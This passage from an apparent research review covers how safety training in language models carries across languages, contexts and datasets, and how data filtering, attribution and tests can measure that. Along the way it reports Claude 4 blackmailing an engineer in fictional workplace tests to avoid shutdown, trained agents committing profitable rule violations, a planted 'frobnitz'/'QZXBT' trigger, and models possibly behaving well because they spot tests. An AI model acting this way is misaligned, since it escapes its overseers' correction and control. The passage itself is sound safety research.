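A prompt in another language can be far from the training context even when its meaning is the same. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that safety behavior learned in languages with plenty of training data often weakens in languages with little. Alignment methods mainly help in languages that the pretraining data covers well. The review also cites evidence that adding new languages during finetuning can disrupt safety behavior the model had already learned.

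Correlational evidence from models' internal representations suggests a reason. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares direct translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. Within a language, the two types of prompt had very similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the representations involved in English safety behavior.

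*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) adds an intervention: disabling the internal safety pathways that languages share with well-resourced ones. Languages that shared more of these pathways were safer to begin with and lost more of that safety when the pathways were disabled. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) takes a similar approach with individual neurons. Gaber and colleagues found that facts depend on shared representations in a similar way.

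The developer with ten contexts should therefore treat an English refusal and its translation as distant from each other until measurements in the model show otherwise. The rare language needs safety examples of its own, and it may need more ordinary text in pretraining before those examples have much effect.

### Broadening the data without losing the tests

The case for covering more contexts extends to ones that developers don't expect models to face soon. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on consequential decisions they might face later, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control. Developers would also vary the circumstances of each decision so that the model learns which features are irrelevant.

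The proposal compares the training data to an island. A test prompt much like the training examples is on land, and one that differs from them in most ways is out at sea. A "lake" is a gap surrounded by training examples, like a fork with four tines when the training set has forks with three and five. A "bay" has training examples on most sides but lies beyond them in one respect, like a fork with six tines. The two forks are equally far from the closest training example, so this distance can't explain why a model is more likely to handle the four-tined one correctly.

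Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 supports broader training. In tests set in fictional workplaces, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame this mainly on safety data that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning environments, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful, training with these additions improved the model's behavior on the workplace tests somewhat faster than training on the plain chats.

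Both the nearest-context and shared-trait views can explain why adding tools to the training prompts helped. The tools made the prompts more like the tests, and they showed the model that safe behavior isn't limited to prompts without tools. OpenAI also reports that training on traits such as honesty and fairness in areas including health, law and business improved alignment on independently built tests. Anthropic found that after midtraining on documents about the intended values, simple chat examples could improve behavior in agentic settings.

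The main objection is that once developers have trained on a context, they can't use it to test whether safety spreads to new ones. In a comment on the broadening proposal, one reader calls the held-out set "the whole hard part". Another reader warns that models may behave well in unusual ethical dilemmas because they recognize them as tests.

Kutasov and colleagues encountered the first problem when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to their workplace tests. They compared this with training on "difficult advice" data, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant what to do. In the best versions of both datasets, the responses explained the ethical reasoning. For the advice data, Claude produced these responses by rewriting its drafts to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

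| Additional training data | Misalignment rate on workplace tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior only | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning and about three times as much data | 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Difficult advice, with the final rewriting | 1% |

The advice data reduced misalignment as much as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the tests, with only 3 million tokens compared with 85 million. It also led to better results on a broader automated assessment. Training directly on the similar dilemmas lowered the misalignment rate on the workplace tests but didn't improve held-out audits, so it made misalignment harder to detect without making the model much safer overall.

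Closeness and volume can't easily explain these results, since a small dataset far from the test matched a large one close to it. The results fit the shared-trait view better, because explaining why an action is wrong leaves the model fewer possible rules to infer. The quality of the responses also mattered a lot, as the advice data was almost useless without the final rewriting. Moving training examples further from the test therefore doesn't help by itself.

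Developers can reduce the conflict between training and testing by rotating the held-out context. With ten contexts, they could train ten experimental models, each on nine contexts, and test each model on the context it missed. If the training recipe works in these tests, they can use it to train the final model on all ten contexts. That would leave no untouched context for testing the final model, so they should permanently keep at least one additional context out of training.

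The choice of held-out context also matters. If the developer in the earlier example divides 1,000 examples equally among nine contexts and holds out the tenth, the weighted sum in the tenth is 96 when it's a tool context and 18 when it's the rare language. Good results in the held-out tool context would be weak evidence of good results in the rare language.

### Filtering data by its effect on a trait

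Filtering usually means removing examples that look harmful. Influence scores can also be used to filter, but they normally measure a training example's effect on one particular response, which contains much besides the trait of interest. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and incidental remarks about identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence scores ranked training data associated with topics such as legal terms and tax relief highest.

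Their method measures influence on the trait itself. They start with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". In the influence formula, the measure of behavior $\varphi$ then becomes

$$\varphi(\theta) = v \cdot a(x, \theta)$$

where $a(x, \theta)$ is the model's activation at one layer when it processes a test input $x$. The rest of the calculation is the same. An example gets a high score if training on it would move the model's activations toward the trait.

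Leaving out the second-derivative matrix and the gradients gives two faster approximations. "Projection difference" compares the training response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model would have given by itself:

$$v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

The "vector filter" uses only $v \cdot a(x, y)$. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for projection difference and 1,170 seconds for the full method. But it can give a high score to a response the model would have written anyway, which would teach the model little.

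Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful. They removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. The full method beat ordinary influence scores on all four. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on everything, which agrees with the filtering results for bad career advice. The fast methods worked well when the harmful data was close to the trait, as with misaligned opinions. They were much less reliable for incorrect solutions to school math problems, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A fast filter may therefore miss examples whose harm shows up only in distant contexts.

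The researchers also filtered a real collection of human-written conversations. Finetuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its harm score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Finetuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a harm score of 0.8. All three harm scores are low on a scale that runs to 100, and training on less data may account for part of the difference in harm between the two finetuned models.

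Removing most of the harmful data may not be enough if training continues for a long time. In Shen's experiments, agents trained entirely on tasks that rewarded violations committed profitable violations in 81.3% of attempts on the outside-service task. When only 25% of the training tasks rewarded violations, the rate was 18.8% after a matched amount of training, but it reached 97.9% with further training on the same mixture. The smaller share delayed the behavior but didn't prevent it, as the total-exposure view would predict.

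### Tracing behavior in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to identify the data responsible for a behavior, because the model's training responses, called *rollouts*, change as it learns. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) examines a behavior whose cause was known because the researcher had planted it. Nautiyal first finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten examples that linked the invented word "frobnitz" to "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the rollouts received a bonus if they contained QZXBT.

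In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The boosted rollouts were therefore a real cause for attribution methods to find.

Standard methods seemed to work, identifying rollouts boosted by a reward bonus at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behavior, worked as well or better in two of three runs. The training algorithm compares rewards within a group of rollouts, so the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. The bonus made rewards unequal, which produced larger gradients. Gradient size therefore showed when the model was learning, but not which rollouts caused it to learn the behavior. When Nautiyal looked only at steps where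 the model had learned something, every method performed close to chance.

Scoring rollouts individually gave unstable results. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked a rollout with the behavior above one without it from the same group, after adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each response. The three runs scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where chance is 0.5. The score for the second model fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a fresh sample of its rollouts.

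In all three runs, the gradient from the QZXBT tokens alone pointed toward the planted behavior when Nautiyal built the comparison from real responses. In a long response, the gradient from the other tokens may hide this signal. Scoring individual tokens could work better than scoring whole rollouts, but a behavior such as flattery has no single token to look for. Developers who use these methods should compare them with gradient size alone, repeat the analysis across several runs, and confirm the result by retraining without the suspected data.

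### Predicting spread before training

It would be cheaper to identify a problem before training than to trace it afterward. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to simulate the effect of a dataset without updating the model. They run the original model on the training examples and average its activations at the last token, which gives a vector $h$ for each layer (unrelated to the distance scale $h$). They then add a multiple of that vector to the model's activations $a$ while it answers test questions:

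$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h$$

If the altered model shows a behavior more often, the prediction is that finetuning would have the same effect. The tests used datasets that seemed unrelated to four preferences but were designed to induce them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favorite.

| Target | Before finetuning | Predicted | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
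| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The Reagan prediction is in the right direction but far too low, and the New York prediction is in the wrong direction. Finetuning on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the method seems to have missed a general effect of finetuning.

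Averaging discards the amount of data, which helps explain the error for Reagan. With $\alpha = 2$, the predicted rate was 17.6% whether the researchers averaged 4 examples or 256, while the finetuned model had trained on 8,747 examples. The multiplier $\alpha$ would have to make up for the missing exposure. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't check which value is best. The method is therefore more useful as a quick warning, taking about a fifth of the computing time of finetuning, than as an estimate of the expression rate.

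In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on a much larger scale. They finetuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. A forecaster had to predict whether a given dataset would make a given failure significantly more common in a given model. They tested it on datasets and more capable models kept out of its training.

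Leading language models did about as well as chance when they made forecasts from reading 100 training examples alone. On a test set balanced so that guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A frontier model scored 86% on the datasets collected by Ye and colleagues, but it only had to identify a behavior that a dataset had been designed to induce. The forecasts here also require judging whether the effect will be large enough in a particular model.

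Models were no better at forecasting the effects of their own finetuning. Chen and colleagues scored forecasters by the probability that they assign a higher risk to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so chance is 0.5. Models forecasting their own failures scored 0.448. Training an open model on past outcomes raised its score from 0.553 to 0.682, but training it instead on written reasoning that had led to good forecasts lowered its score slightly, to 0.542.

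In the best forecaster, a language model searched the dataset and rated how consistently it encouraged each kind of failure. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often that failure usually appears and how often the target model already showed it. This system scored 0.801, with 69.7% accuracy on the balanced test. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so always forecasting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17. The system's error was 0.134, a modest improvement.

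The forecaster's predictions depended mostly on the dataset's highest rating for *any* failure, rather than its rating for the failure being predicted. That highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after finetuning. Data that strongly encourages one kind of misconduct therefore tends to increase several kinds, which fits the shared-trait view.

Using the forecasts to filter data had less certain benefits. Removing flagged examples from ordinary chat data usually reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice tests. In an automated audit with open-ended conversations, GPT-4.1 was slightly better aligned when trained on the filtered data than on all the data, but the difference was within the margin of error. For now, a forecast can help developers decide which datasets to inspect first, but it can't replace testing the finetuned model.

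### Designing the tests

Tests should include prompts that resemble each source of training data. If a dataset uses a particular template, system prompt or unusual vocabulary, testers can add that feature to ordinary requests and compare the responses with and without it. Murray and colleagues' automated search took its prompt features from Tülu 3's finetuning data. Some of the links it found in Tülu 3 came from finetuning and survived later reinforcement learning, so testers should cover early datasets as well as the latest one. Such prompts are especially important after developers add harmless examples, which can strengthen a trigger while improving results on ordinary prompts.

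Test reports should also state how far each prompt is from the training data. An average rate of 5% could mean that a model misbehaves 5% of the time at every distance, or that it never does so near its safety data and does so 10% of the time further away. Testers can distinguish these cases by grouping prompts by distance and giving the rate for each group.

The distance should be measured from the model's activations rather than from descriptions of the data. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how this changed their adherence to 66 values. They then tested whether similarity between values, calculated before training, predicted how much training on one value strengthened another. Similarity between written descriptions had a rank correlation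 of only 0.05 with this effect. The best measures based on the model's activations, calculated from example responses that supported or opposed each value, reached 0.45.

These distances are between values, while a test report needs distances between contexts. Even so, the comparison agrees with Kwon and colleagues' finding that hidden states predicted a behavior's return far better than the text of the prompts did. A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so contexts at a small distance still need testing, though a large distance is a reason to test more thoroughly.

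The number of attempts limits what a test with no violations can show. If an agent breaks no rules in 48 independent attempts, its true violation rate could still be about 6%, because the chance of no violations at that rate is $0.94^{48}$, or roughly 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a violation. Testers need that many in each distance band, because a lack of violations close to the training data doesn't make up for a small sample further away.

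Developers should judge datasets in combination. Accidental triggers, like the elaborate wording that led Tülu 3 to write code, depend on what the other datasets lack, so inspecting each dataset separately won't reveal them. Ten datasets can be combined in 1,023 ways, too many to train a model on each, but developers can train one model on all ten datasets and ten more that each leave one out. If removing a dataset changes behavior in a context the dataset doesn't cover, its influence has spread to that context.

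When two datasets teach the same behavior, leaving out one at a time can fail to reveal the effect of either, because the other is enough to keep the behavior. Developers can catch some of these cases by also removing together pairs of datasets that share a format, a source or a high score for the same trait.
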